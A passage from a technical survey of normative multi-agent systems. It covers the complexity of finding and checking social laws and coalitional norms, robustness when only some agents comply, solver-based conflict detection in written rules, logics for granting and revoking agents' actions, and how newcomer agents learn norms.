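The definition of a useful law does not cover speed. The winding route described earlier meets it, but on a grid with n rows and n columns, a trip to a nearby point may take about n² steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz also give a law for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarse grid of one-way lanes over the original grid, and robots cross the junctions of these lanes in order of arrival. If there are few robots compared with n, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n.

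Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem of choosing truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". We build an agent whose states stand in a row, with one step for each clause, and whose actions are named x, not-x, y, not-y and so on. At the example clause, action x moves the agent forward only if the law forbids not-x, action y only if it forbids not-y, and action not-z only if it forbids z. To reach the end, the agent needs a legal action at every step whose opposite action is illegal. A law that allows this gives truth values that satisfy all the clauses, so a fast method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

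Shoham and Tennenholtz then look for easier cases. Let n now be the number of states of an agent, and suppose that the number of transitions that can change any given state is at most about log n. The problem is still NP-complete, but it becomes polynomial if three further conditions hold:

- The number of focal states is bounded by a constant.
- Between any two focal states there is a legal plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
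- Some such plan takes at most about log n / log log n steps.

If we drop any one of these, the problem is NP-complete again. The odd-looking bound on the length of plans comes from counting. With log n options at each step, the number of paths of that length is

(log n)^(log n / log log n) = n

so a program can try them all. Because there are only a few pairs of focal states, it can also try all combinations of paths and check that no path uses an action that another path needs the law to forbid.

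The problem can also be solved in polynomial time for modular agents. The state of a modular agent consists of about log n components, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm. Each component has a constant number of possible values, and only a constant number of laws affect how it changes. For instance, a rule about shutting windows doesn't affect where a robot ends up when it moves.

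Shoham and Tennenholtz do not regard NP-completeness as entirely bad news, because a designer computes a law once, before the system runs. If the agents or their abilities keep changing, the designer may have to repeat the computation, which weakens this argument.

### Checking a law and finding one

*Social Laws in Alternating Time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) lets a designer choose aims other than moving between focal states. The aim can be anything expressible in ATL, the logic of what coalitions can achieve over time. A law specifies which actions each agent may not take in each state, and it must leave every agent at least one action in every state.

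Effectiveness is the question of whether a given law achieves the aim, and feasibility is whether any law does. To check effectiveness, a program deletes the forbidden actions from the concurrent game structure and runs an ordinary ATL model checker on the rest. Wu, Wang and Xie (2011) report in *A Framework for Coalitional Normative Systems* that effectiveness can be checked in polynomial time and that feasibility is NP-complete.

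In the shared log example, suppose the aim is that the log is certain to be updated in the next state, or ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (updated). To test the law "a may not wait and b may not write", we delete a's wait action and b's write action. This leaves only the joint action in which a writes and b waits, which updates the log, so the law is effective.

To test feasibility by brute force, we check every possible law. For each agent, a law can forbid writing, forbid waiting, or forbid nothing, so there are nine possible laws for two agents. Two of them are effective, the one above and its mirror image. With ten states, each with its own prohibitions, there would be 3²⁰ laws, or about 3.5 billion. A good search algorithm can often skip most of them, but no known algorithm can always do so.

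Deleting actions can remove outcomes but never add any. Wu and colleagues describe a general version of this result, established by van der Hoek and his co-authors. If a formula expresses only what all the agents can achieve together, and it is false before a law comes into force, it remains false afterwards. The test for joint satisfiability is a formula of this kind, so a designer can't repair conflicting duties by adding prohibitions, and has to change or drop a duty or alter the system.

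### Norms for coalitions

Ordinary laws, which restrict agents one at a time, can forbid more than we want. Suppose we want to prevent a corrupted log but still let either agent be the one that writes. To prevent corruption, an ordinary law has to forbid either agent a or agent b to write, and then that agent can never update the log.

Wu and colleagues therefore study norms that forbid joint actions. A coalitional norm can forbid agents a and b from writing at the same time while allowing the other three joint actions. But the members of the coalition then have to communicate before they act, because neither can tell from its own choice alone whether it is complying.

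Such a norm also makes the agents' choices interdependent. If a writes, the only legal joint action has b waiting, and vice versa. Under the norm, each agent alone can therefore guarantee that it writes, but they can't both write. The earlier result that duties of separate, effective bearers are jointly satisfiable depends on their choices being independent, so a designer can't rely on it for abilities computed under a coalitional norm.

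In this framework we can also write the original rulebook for the log as a set of forbidden joint actions:

| Duty | Joint actions it forbids |
|---|---|
| a must write | a waits and b writes; both wait |
| b must write | a writes and b waits; both wait |
| the pair must keep the log uncorrupted | both write |

Together, the duties forbid all four joint actions. Wu and colleagues require a norm to leave at least one joint action in every state, so they would not count this rulebook as a norm. Duties about a single step can be jointly satisfied exactly when they meet this requirement. A program can test this by marking the joint actions that each duty forbids and checking whether any remain unmarked.

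Coalitional norms are about as hard to handle as ordinary laws. Checking effectiveness takes polynomial time, but feasibility is NP-complete even with only one agent, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible norms, not from interaction between agents.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a norm for coalition C can't give a new ability to a coalition that contains all of C, or take an ability away from a coalition that has no members in C. For example, a norm that requires agent a to wait lets agent b guarantee an update, but it gives a and b together no new ability.

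If several norms are effective, the designer can compare them by two standards. A norm is minimal if no effective norm for the same coalition forbids strictly less. It is compact if no proper part of the coalition has an effective norm of its own, so that as few agents as possible have to negotiate. The two standards can favour different norms. If the aim is only to prevent corruption, the norm against joint writing is minimal for {a, b}, but it isn't compact, because forbidding a to write would be enough and would require no negotiation.

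Checking either property is co-NP-complete, since a better norm is a counterexample. To check that a coalition is a smallest one that can secure the aim, a program has to confirm that the coalition has an effective norm and that no smaller part of it does. This problem is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP question.

### When only some agents comply

All of these checks assume that every agent obeys the norms. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, extend their 2008 paper on agents that may disobey. They call a coalition sufficient if the norms' aim holds whenever all its members comply, whether or not other agents do. They call a coalition necessary if the aim holds only when all its members comply.

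In their models only one agent acts at a time, but the agents in the log example act simultaneously, so the check needs a small change. An agent that complies loses its forbidden actions, and an agent that doesn't comply may do anything open to it. Under the repaired rulebook, in which a must write and b must wait, the check gives these results:

| Agents that comply | Possible states of the log | Certain to be uncorrupted? | Certain to be updated? |
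|---|---|---|---|
| none | corrupted, updated or stale | no | no |
| a | corrupted or updated | no | no |
| b | updated or stale | yes | no |
| a and b | updated | yes | yes |

For an uncorrupted log, {b} is both sufficient and necessary. For a guaranteed update, {a, b} is both.

A program can test whether a coalition is sufficient by deleting its members' forbidden actions and checking the aim once, if the aim says that something is true on every possible path. Compliance by other agents only removes paths, so it cannot make such an aim false. A single check can give the wrong answer when the aim requires something to remain possible. Suppose the designer wants it to remain possible that b updates the log while a waits. This is possible when nobody complies, so the empty coalition passes the check. But the empty coalition is not sufficient, because a no longer waits if a complies, and b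 no longer updates the log if b complies.

For such aims, a program may have to consider every larger coalition, and their number doubles with each additional agent. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that testing sufficiency is co-NP-complete in general but takes polynomial time for aims about every path. Testing necessity is co-NP-complete.

Their main example has four agents that share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Agent a needs the printer and a computer, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a computer, and d only a scanner. The norm tells an agent that holds everything it needs to release it at its next turn, and the aim is that every agent gets what it needs again and again. Both a and b have to comply, since either could keep the printer forever. But that is not enough, because c and d could keep both scanners and leave b without one. If c or d also complies, the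 aim is achieved.

Ågotnes and colleagues also measure the robustness of a set of norms by its resilience, the largest number k such that any k agents can ignore the norms without defeating the aim. In the printer example, resilience is zero, because agent a alone can defeat the aim. If all four agents needed only a computer, resilience would be two, because any two agents could keep a computer each while the others took turns with the third. Computing resilience is as hard as testing sufficiency.

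A count may not show which agents matter. In the log, resilience for avoiding corruption is zero, even though a can disobey without causing harm as long as b obeys. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also define a logic in which designers can describe the coalitions whose compliance is enough. In one of their examples, a system will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works.

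A designer who knows which agents are reliable can also search for norms that succeed even if only those agents comply. If only a is reliable, "a must wait" prevents corruption, but no norm guarantees an update, because b may do anything. This search is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and co-NP and is probably harder than either, because the program has to find a norm and then show that it works for every possible set of additional compliers.

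### Checking written requirements

Designers often have written rules before anyone has built a model with states and transitions. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) test such rules directly in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. Their tool reads rules of the form "when this event happens, that response must follow within a time limit, unless some condition holds". It translates them into first-order logic and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a timed sequence of events that satisfies all the formulas.

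To find conflicts, the tool takes one rule at a time, adds the statement that its trigger occurs, and runs the solver to check whether all the rules can still be satisfied. Without that statement, the check would reveal little, because the rules are conditional and a sequence in which no trigger occurs satisfies all of them. For example, one rule requires a care robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is not underdressed, and another forbids it from opening them for 40 minutes after a request. If a user who is not underdressed makes a request, the robot can't obey both rules, so the solver finds no solution.

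Other conflicts depend on timing. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of a call for support, and must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a certain kind of request. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the robot still has 5 minutes to open them after the ban ends. If it comes 10 minutes after the call, the ban covers all the remaining time. The tool detects such cases by looking for situations in which bans cover the whole period allowed for a response. Feng and colleagues prove that the conflicts it reports this way are real, but the method does not handle every kind of situational conflict.

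The same solver can find other faults:

- A rule is redundant if no sequence of events breaks it while obeying all the others.
- The rules are too restrictive if no sequence of events obeys them and also achieves something the system is meant to do.
- They are insufficient if some sequence obeys them all and still includes something harmful.

The test for restrictiveness gives a good example of three demands that clash even though any two of them are compatible. One rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The robot therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but its designers want it to stay for at least 30.

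Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine projects, including a robot that helps people dress, a drone system for detecting tree diseases and a hospital triage system. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others wrote 233 rules for the projects, 15 to 39 for each. The tool took less than a minute per project. It found 20 situational conflicts, each involving two or three rules, and the people who wrote the rules accepted all of them as genuine. They also confirmed 8 redundancies, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 gaps, and dismissed 6 reported gaps as spurious.

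The rule writers had already reviewed their rules carefully by hand and missed these conflicts. The evidence is limited, however, because the rule writers co-authored the paper, though they worked separately from the tool's developers, and no control group looked for the faults without the tool.

The rules in these projects don't specify who bears each duty. The solver can choose the whole system's responses, as though one designer controlled every part. A successful check therefore shows something closer to joint satisfiability than to effectiveness, and it doesn't establish that any particular agent can fulfil its duty without help.

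### Naming the norms that clash

If a rulebook has 39 rules, it is not much help to learn only that they conflict. When a solver finds that formulas can't all be true, it can also produce a proof, and the formulas that the proof uses form an unsatisfiable core. For the log, a proof might run as follows:

1. Agent a writes (a's duty).
2. Agent b writes (b's duty).
3. If both write, the log is corrupted (a fact about the system).
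4. The log is corrupted (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. The log is not corrupted (the pair's duty).
6. Contradiction (from 4 and 5).

A program traces the proof back from the contradiction to the formulas it came from, which are the three duties and the fact about the log. If the rulebook also contained a duty for agent a to record the time, that duty would not appear in the proof, and the designer could ignore it. The core includes the fact because the designer could also resolve the conflict by changing it, for example by adding a second write slot.

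Feng and colleagues' tool traces proofs in this way and also highlights the parts of each rule that the proof needs, such as a trigger or a deadline. When a conflict arises only in some situations, the tool first uses the solver to find such a situation and then proves that the rules clash in it. The designer sees the clashing clauses and a sequence of events that leads to the clash.

A proof can use norms it doesn't need, so a core may be larger than necessary. To shrink it, a program removes one norm at a time and runs the solver again. If the remaining norms still conflict, the removed norm stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. At the end, removing any one of the remaining norms would resolve this conflict.

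The norms may contain many other conflicts, though. Suppose ten agents each have a duty to write to a log with five slots, and the group has a duty to keep the log uncorrupted. Any six of the duties to write conflict with the group's duty, so there are 210 cores, one for each way to choose six agents out of ten. A designer who repairs one core has to run the check again to find the others, and listing every core can take exponential time.

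### Choosing which norms to drop

To make a rulebook satisfiable by dropping norms, we have to drop at least one from every minimal conflict. The original log example has only one such conflict, so dropping any one of the three duties is enough. With ten agents and five slots, we could drop five of the duties to write, or just the group's duty.

An algorithm that drops as few norms as possible would drop the group's duty and let the agents corrupt the log. Counting norms is therefore a poor guide when one of them protects something that the others put at risk. The designer can instead give each norm a weight and have the algorithm find the set with the lowest total weight whose removal resolves the conflict, but the algorithm can't determine the weights.

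If every conflict were between two norms, we could draw a graph with a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict. We could then colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Norms of the same colour would not conflict, so we could keep the colour with the greatest total weight and drop the rest. This can drop more norms than necessary, because a larger set without conflicts may include norms of several colours.

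The method fails on the log rulebook. Any two of its duties are compatible, so the graph has no lines, one colour is enough for all three points, and the method drops nothing. The same would happen with the three demands on the care robot after a fall. Feng and colleagues note that an earlier tool for the same rule language was limited to interactions between two rules, while some conflicts in their projects involved three.

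A method based on arguments avoids this problem if an argument can combine several norms. In the log example, "a must write and b must write, so the log will be corrupted" is one argument, and it attacks the argument that the log must stay uncorrupted. If each argument uses only one norm, each attack again involves only two norms.

In practice, people may prefer to rewrite norms rather than delete them. In the projects that Feng and colleagues studied, 60% of the changes added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. These figures cover all kinds of faults, most of which were gaps, and the natural way to fix a gap is to add a rule. But SafeSCAD, which monitors whether drivers are attentive, had 8 of the 20 conflicts, and its rule writers refined nine rules and deleted only two. Many conflicts arise only in unusual circumstances, and an exception for those circumstances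 keeps the rule in force everywhere else.

### Why polynomial can still be expensive

The polynomial time bounds above are relative to the size of the model. When agents act simultaneously, the model includes a table of joint actions. If each of k agents has d actions, this table has dᵏ entries for every state, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. With many agents, even an algorithm that reads each entry only once may take too long to be practical, although its running time is polynomial in the size of the model.

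Wu and colleagues treat the number of agents as a constant, as is usual for ATL. Without this assumption, a program could not write down a coalitional norm in polynomial time, because the norm may have to list a large share of the joint actions. They suggest that future work treat the number of agents as a variable.

The other approaches avoid the table. In the models of Ågotnes and colleagues, only one agent acts at a time, so each transition records one agent's move. But a state still has to record every agent's situation, such as who holds which scanner, so the number of states can also grow exponentially. Shoham and Tennenholtz measure size by the states of a single agent, which keeps the model small, but someone first has to work out what each action can lead to when all the other agents obey the law.

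A designer can also describe the system with formulas instead of a table. In the log example, one formula defines when the log becomes corrupted, and a solver searches for choices that satisfy both that formula and the duties. For thirty agents, the formulas need thirty variables, while the table would need about a billion rows.

The problem can be hard in the worst case even when its description is short, as 3-SAT again shows. Each agent chooses "true" or "false", and each clause becomes a duty for the group of agents it mentions. For "x or y or not z", the group {x, y, z} must ensure that x or y chooses true or z chooses false. Each group can fulfil its own duty with seven of its eight joint actions, but the duties are jointly satisfiable exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies all the clauses. Testing joint satisfiability is therefore NP-complete, even for a single step and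 groups of at most three agents. The difficulty comes from agents that belong to several groups, because if no groups overlapped, the duties would always be jointly satisfiable.

In the table below, the agents and their actions are fixed. "The model" includes the full table of joint actions wherever agents act simultaneously.

| Problem | Input | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one joint action fulfil all the duties? | the model and the duties | polynomial | search through the table |
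| The same | formulas that describe the system and the duties | NP-complete | argument from 3-SAT above |
| Is there a useful law? | one agent's states, actions and focal states | NP-complete | Shoham and Tennenholtz |
| The same, with few transitions per state, few focal states and short, predictable plans | as above | polynomial | Shoham and Tennenholtz |
| The same, for modular agents | as above | polynomial | Shoham and Tennenholtz |
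| Does this law achieve the aim? | the model, the law and an ATL formula | polynomial | van der Hoek and colleagues |
| Does any law achieve the aim? | the model and an ATL formula | NP-complete | van der Hoek and colleagues |
| Does this coalitional norm achieve the aim? | the model, the norm and the aim | polynomial (PTIME-complete) | Wu and colleagues |
| Does any norm for this coalition achieve it? | the model, the coalition and the aim | NP-complete | Wu and colleagues |
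| Is this norm minimal, or compact? | the model, the norm and the aim | co-NP-complete | Wu and colleagues |
| Is this a smallest coalition that can secure the aim? | the model, the coalition and the aim | DP-complete | Wu and colleagues |
| Is this coalition's compliance sufficient? | the model, the norms, the coalition and the aim | co-NP-complete; polynomial for aims about every path | Ågotnes and colleagues |
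| Is this coalition's compliance necessary? | as above | co-NP-complete | Ågotnes and colleagues |
| Are there norms for which this coalition's compliance is sufficient? | the model, the coalition and the aim | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Ågotnes and colleagues |
| Do written rules conflict? | 15 to 39 timed rules per project | under a minute in each of nine projects (measured) | Feng and colleagues |

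## When agents gain or lose abilities

The checks described so far assume that each agent has a fixed set of possible actions. But a programmer may give an agent a new tool, an operator may take one away, and further training may give an agent a new ability. After such a change, a designer's earlier results may no longer hold, even if the agents and their duties stay the same.

### Which results survive

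Suppose an agent gains an action, and every joint action that was already possible still leads to the same state. Duties that must be fulfilled in the next state remain jointly satisfiable if they were before, because the agents can still take the joint action that fulfils them all. Duties over time also remain jointly satisfiable, because the agents can follow their old strategies and take the system along the same path. Duties about what agents can do are an exception. For example, if agent a must keep the log in a state where agent b cannot corrupt it, b's new action may break this duty even if b never uses it.

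Effectiveness is more fragile. A coalition's guarantee has to hold whatever the other agents do, and an outsider's new action is one more thing they might do. A member's new action does no harm, because the coalition can ignore it. When agents lose actions, the pattern reverses:

| Change | Jointly satisfiable duties | What coalition C can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| a member of C gains an action | remain satisfiable | C loses nothing and may gain |
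| an outsider gains an action | remain satisfiable | C may lose and cannot gain |
| a member of C loses an action | may become unsatisfiable | C may lose and cannot gain |
| an outsider loses an action | may become unsatisfiable | C loses nothing and may gain |

These facts follow directly from the definition of effectiveness. The coalition of all agents has no outsiders, so its guarantees still hold when any agent gains an ability. Every agent is an outsider to the empty coalition, so any gain may break a guarantee of the form [∅] (no harm). In a fixed system, this is the strongest kind of safety guarantee.

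In the shared log example, suppose that b can at first only wait. Agent a can guarantee an update by writing, and the log goes stale if a waits. Then b learns to write, as in the original example. Agent a can no longer guarantee an update, since b may write too, but the pair {a, b} still can. Agent a's duty to update the log remains satisfiable, but a designer who accepts the ability reading of "ought implies can" has to withdraw it, although nothing about a has changed.

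The change also makes a proof inapplicable, though its conclusion still holds. While b can only wait, a can guarantee an update and b can guarantee that it waits, so the result about separate bearers shows that a's duty to ensure an update and b's duty to wait are jointly satisfiable. Once b can write, a can no longer guarantee an update, so the result doesn't apply. The duties are still jointly satisfiable, because a can write while b waits.

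Forbidding b to write restores a's guarantee, but the guarantee now depends on b obeying the ban, whereas before b was unable to write. The ban also prevents b from standing in for a when a is offline. Forbidding only simultaneous writes would let b stand in, but the agents would then have to communicate before they act.

After such a change, the designer has to ask what new harm has become possible, as well as run the old test again. While b could only wait, nobody could corrupt the log, so the rulebook may contain no duty to keep it uncorrupted. Once b can write, the old duties still all pass the test, even if none of them protects the log.

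### Granting and revoking actions

Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), whose robots carried Bob's oxygen tank in an earlier example, extend ATL so that formulas can describe such changes. Their logic, ATL-D, adds two operators:

- [φ: α → A]⁺ψ means that ψ is true after the agents in A receive action α in every state where φ holds.
- [φ: α → A]⁻ψ means that ψ is true after they lose α in every state where φ holds.

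A further formula, has(a, α), is true if agent a currently has action α. With ⊤ as a condition that always holds, the following three formulas are all true while b can only wait:

⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X (updated)

[⊤: write → {b}]⁺ ¬⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X (updated)

[⊤: write → {b}]⁺ [⊤: write → {b}]⁻ ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X (updated)

They state that agent a can guarantee an update, loses this ability when agent b learns to write, and regains it when b can no longer write.

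Every agent must keep at least one action in every state. If a revocation would leave an agent with no actions in a state, the agent keeps all the actions it had in that state. A ban can therefore fail without warning. If agent b can write and wait, revoking both actions at once changes nothing, but revoking write and then wait leaves b able only to wait. A designer can use has(b, write) to check that a ban on writing took effect.

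In the oxygen-tank example, the duty to deliver the tank conflicted with the duty to keep it out of the heat on the way, because the second robot, r2, could not move right and the only route led over the warm balcony. If r2 receives the action "right", the robots can take the tank straight to Bob and fulfil both duties. They could still choose the balcony, so Galimullin and colleagues also revoke the first robot's action "left" everywhere outside Bob's room:

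[⊤: right → {r2}]⁺ [¬at Bob: left → {r1}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ at Bob R not warm

This formula is true in the salon. Since r1 can now only pull right, the tank either goes to Bob or, if r2 pulls left, stays where it is. The revocation also lets r2 guarantee delivery by pulling right, because r1 can no longer oppose it. Without the grant, the revocation would have made delivery impossible, because r1 could pull only right and r2 only left, so the tank would never leave the salon.

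The ATL formulas that describe an agent's present abilities do not determine what it could do after learning a new action. Galimullin and colleagues prove this with two systems that each have one agent. The first has a single state, in which p is true, and both of the agent's actions, α and β, keep it there. In the second system, β would lead to a state where p is false, but the agent has only α. No ATL formula distinguishes the two starting states, because in both systems the agent can only keep p true. Once the agent has β, it can make p false in the second system but not in the first.

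Revoking an action has the same effect on the model as a social law that everyone obeys, and Galimullin and colleagues show how to translate one into the other. The laws of van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge list the states in which an agent may not take an action, while ATL-D selects states by a condition. If each state has its own label, a condition can pick out any state. A law then guarantees that its aim always holds if and only if the matching revocation guarantees it too.

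### Finding a change that works

Model checking for ATL-D is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. A model checker applies the updates and then runs the usual ATL algorithm on the result.

Finding an update is harder. In the bounded update existence problem, the designer specifies an aim and a maximum length, and the program has to determine whether any sequence of updates within that length achieves the aim. Galimullin and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even when the updates are all grants or all revocations. The limit on length is useful because designers usually want to change a working system as little as possible.

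A designer can sometimes make conflicting duties jointly satisfiable by granting agents additional actions, which prohibitions alone can't do, as the previous section explained. Suppose the model includes a "short write" that fills half of the log's slot. If both agents receive this action, both can write without corrupting the log, so they can fulfil all three of the original duties.

### When a new action carries information

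ATEL-D extends the logic to include what agents know. It assumes that agents always know which actions they have. An agent that receives an action only in certain states therefore learns whether it is in one of those states. The designer may inform other agents too.

Suppose robot r2 has only a temperature sensor, so it can't tell the salon from Bob's room, and robot r1 has only a Wi-Fi detector, so it can't tell the salon from the balcony. If r2 gains the action "right" in every state, neither robot learns where it is, so they still have no reliable way to reach Bob in one step. If r2 gains the action only in the salon and r1 is told about this condition, both robots know when they are in the salon and can go straight to Bob.

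Model checking for ATEL-D is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, the same as for ATEL without updates. Granting an action may also reveal too much. If a rulebook required the robots' location to stay secret from r2, granting the action only in the salon would break that rule.

### Other ways to change a system

LAMB, an earlier logic from *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025), can change more of the system but not the set of actions. Every agent has every action in every state. Updates can change which facts hold in a state, where a joint action leads, and which states exist.

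To model b's learning in LAMB, a designer could start with a "write" action for b that has the same effect as waiting, and then redirect its transitions. Redirecting them breaks the assumption that old joint actions keep their results. Before the change, both agents can take "write" and the log is updated, so a checker that looked only at action names would find the three original duties satisfiable. After the change, the duties conflict. LAMB can similarly represent a disk that becomes read-only, where an agent keeps its action but it stops working.

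*Dictatorial Dynamic Coalition Logic*, by Galimullin and Ågotnes, extends coalition logic with updates that grant or revoke one agent's power to force an outcome whatever the others do. In their example, agent a can pour coffee for herself, for both agents or for nobody, and agent b, a polite guest, can do nothing. An update gives b the power to get coffee whenever b has none. In the initial state, b's new action results in both having coffee, whatever a does. Before the update, a could force any of the three outcomes, but now a can force only the one where both have coffee.

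A single update cannot grant such powers to two agents in the same state, because each agent's action might have to override the other's. Two successive updates can, but the later grant prevails when the two actions clash. The order of the updates can therefore determine which agent is able to fulfil its duty.

| Logic | What an update changes | Do the remaining joint actions keep their results? | Model checking |
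|---|---|---|---|
| ATL-D | which actions agents have | yes | P-complete |
| ATEL-D | which actions agents have and what they know | yes | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| LAMB | facts, transitions and states | not always | P-complete |
| dynamic coalition logic | one agent's power to force an outcome | yes | P-complete |

Abilities can also move from one agent to another. *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014) describes a logic in which each agent controls certain true-or-false variables and can give control of a variable to another agent. Such a transfer never changes whether duties about the variables' values are jointly satisfiable, because the agents together still control the same variables. Only coalitions with exactly one of the two agents gain or lose power. After a transfer, a designer may therefore have to reassign duties but never has to drop one because of a new conflict.

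### When new options change the duties themselves

So far the duties have stayed fixed. If a designer derives duties from a ranking of outcomes, as Horty does with dominance, new actions can change the duties too. The table below uses the code on which only an updated log is ideal:

| | b waits | b writes (new) |
|---|---|---|
| **a writes** | updated, 1 | corrupted, 0 |
| **a waits** | stale, 0 | updated, 1 |

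While b can only wait, a ought to write, because writing is better for a than waiting. Once b can write, neither of a's actions dominates the other, so a has no duty to do either. If the code counts only corruption as bad, b's learning to write creates a duty for a instead of removing one. At first a has no duty, because nothing it does can corrupt the log, but once b can write, a ought to wait.

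An agent's own learning can have the same kind of effect. Suppose agent a learns to merge its entry with b's, and merging updates the log whether or not b writes. Under the update code, merging dominates both writing and waiting, so a ought to merge.

New options can also create conflicts between derived duties. In the earlier rescue at sea, suppose Charlotte has not yet learned to operate the dinghy. Then the only possible rescue is for Angela and Bob to swim out together, and every duty that involves Bob requires him to swim. Once Charlotte learns, she and Bob have a duty as a pair that requires him to join her, which creates the conflict described earlier. The old duties remain jointly satisfiable, as they must, but one of them has been replaced. A designer who derives duties from a ranking should therefore derive them again after each change in the agents' abilities.

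Agents can fulfil all their derived duties together if the duties all come from one ranking and, for any two bearers, either they share no members or one contains the other. This condition concerns only who bears the duties, so the result does not need rechecking when the agents' actions change, as long as each agent has finitely many actions and their choices remain independent.

### Abilities that nobody has written down

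All these logics require someone to write the new action and its effects into the model. In ATL-D, the model already contains an action's transitions before any agent has the action, and granting it to an agent only enables them. Galimullin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a complete list of possible actions, and they leave actions outside that list to future work.

Nobody has a complete list of a trained system's abilities. Developers estimate them by testing the system, but a failed test is weak evidence of inability because the system might have succeeded with other instructions or better tools.

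An ability that testers miss affects the results in the same way as one the agent learns later. If the model omits one of agent b's actions, a finding that duties are jointly satisfiable still holds, but a finding that duties conflict, or that agent a can guarantee an update, may be wrong. If testers assume an agent has an ability it lacks, they may find duties satisfiable when they are not.

Tests also yield success rates, while a concurrent game structure only records whether an agent has an action. Suppose b's attempts to write succeed nine times out of ten. The designer can treat chance as an extra agent, but then b cannot guarantee that it writes. Alternatively, she can count b as able to write if its success rate is above some threshold, and accept that b will sometimes fail to fulfil a duty the model classes as achievable.

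### Actions, policies and norms

Learning a new action is different from learning a new policy, which is a way of choosing among the actions an agent already has. A new policy changes how likely a breach is, but not what any coalition can guarantee. Suppose b could always write but never did, until training taught it to write in every round. The table of joint actions stays the same. Before the training, agent a succeeded every time it wrote, but it could not guarantee an update because b could have written too.

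This distinction depends on how finely the model divides up actions. An agent that can press every key on a keyboard is able, in ATL's sense, to write any program. A designer who finds this too broad can treat a routine, such as merging two log entries, as one action and add it to the model only when the agent can perform it reliably.

An agent may also have all the actions it needs and still not know the norms. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, study a newcomer that knows a list of possible sets of norms but not which set is in force. It sees only part of what happens. They ask two questions:

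- Will the newcomer eventually recognise the norms, whatever it does?
- Is there some way for it to recognise them?

In one example, producers supply goods to consumers. The norms may require each producer to serve consumers either in a fixed rotation or in the order they asked. A new consumer sees only who else is currently requesting the same goods. If everyone always wants the same item, both sets of norms result in the same sequence of deliveries, so the newcomer can never tell which set is in force.

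Huang and colleagues then give the newcomer the ability to cancel its request and make it again. Under the queue, this moves it behind consumers who asked in the meantime, but under the rotation it keeps its place. The newcomer can now find out which norms apply, but only if it uses the new ability in the right way. If the rotation instead skips every other consumer, the newcomer will recognise the norms whatever it does.

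A program can check in polynomial time whether the newcomer will always recognise the norms. It looks for pairs of histories, one under the actual norms and one under an alternative, that look the same to the newcomer. If some pair can continue forever, the newcomer may never recognise them. Deciding whether there is some way to recognise the norms is PSPACE-complete, because the program has to consider the set of all states compatible with what the newcomer has seen, and there are exponentially many such sets.

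However, the formal definition of "some way" requires only one possible course of events that would reveal the norms, and that course may depend on other agents' choices. The definition is therefore closer to joint satisfiability than to effectiveness. A designer who wants the newcomer to be able to learn the norms by its own efforts needs a stronger test.

### Experiments with newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn unfamiliar norms. The model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a place such as a café, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer can move in four directions or wait. A hidden norm forbids some moves, but the newcomer can still make them, so it can't infer that a move is permitted from being able to make it. An agent that breaks the norm is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see.

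The 50 norms are arbitrary so that models cannot rely on customs they already know. Some restrict where agents may go, and others prescribe a rhythm of moving and waiting, the shape of a queue, or who may take which seat. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. It must then complete tasks in new situations without breaking it, and it can't revise its beliefs during these tasks.

The best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of the tests. Models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations, but they learned little from watching other agents obey or be sanctioned. Fine-tuning may not be enough to fix this. The tests' rules are stranger than most real ones, but the sanctions are unusually clear and reliable, so it is hard to tell whether models would do better in real settings. A designer who has a written rulebook should give it to the newcomer.

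A newcomer may also learn norms that don't exist. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests this by giving individual agents habits that the community does not enforce, such as writing in lower case, and measuring how often the newcomer copies them.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, found many such errors in a different kind of learner. Their newcomer used probabilities to infer norms from the behaviour of three experienced agents, without seeing any sanctions. Five of the 68 candidate norms were in force. After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the others kept the river clean and pollution never got that high.

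False prohibitions like this can make a newcomer believe that its duties conflict when they do not. The opposite error occurred with a real norm that required farmers to pay the agents who cleaned the river. A farmer had to chase its cleaner to pay it, and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in this norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the newcomer often took the difficulty of complying as evidence that there was no norm.

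A newcomer to the shared log could make the same mistake. If a and b respond to their conflicting duties by taking turns, the newcomer never sees both write in the same round and may infer that only one of them has to write each round. It would then learn norms that everyone can obey and miss the conflict in the actual rulebook.

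## When agents join, leave or multiply

Users may connect new agents to a running system, agents may crash or withdraw, and an operator may start more agents to handle more work. Such changes can make duties conflict even if nobody changes the norms and no agent learns anything new. We assume here that each agent chooses independently of the others. The next section covers identical copies, which may all choose alike.

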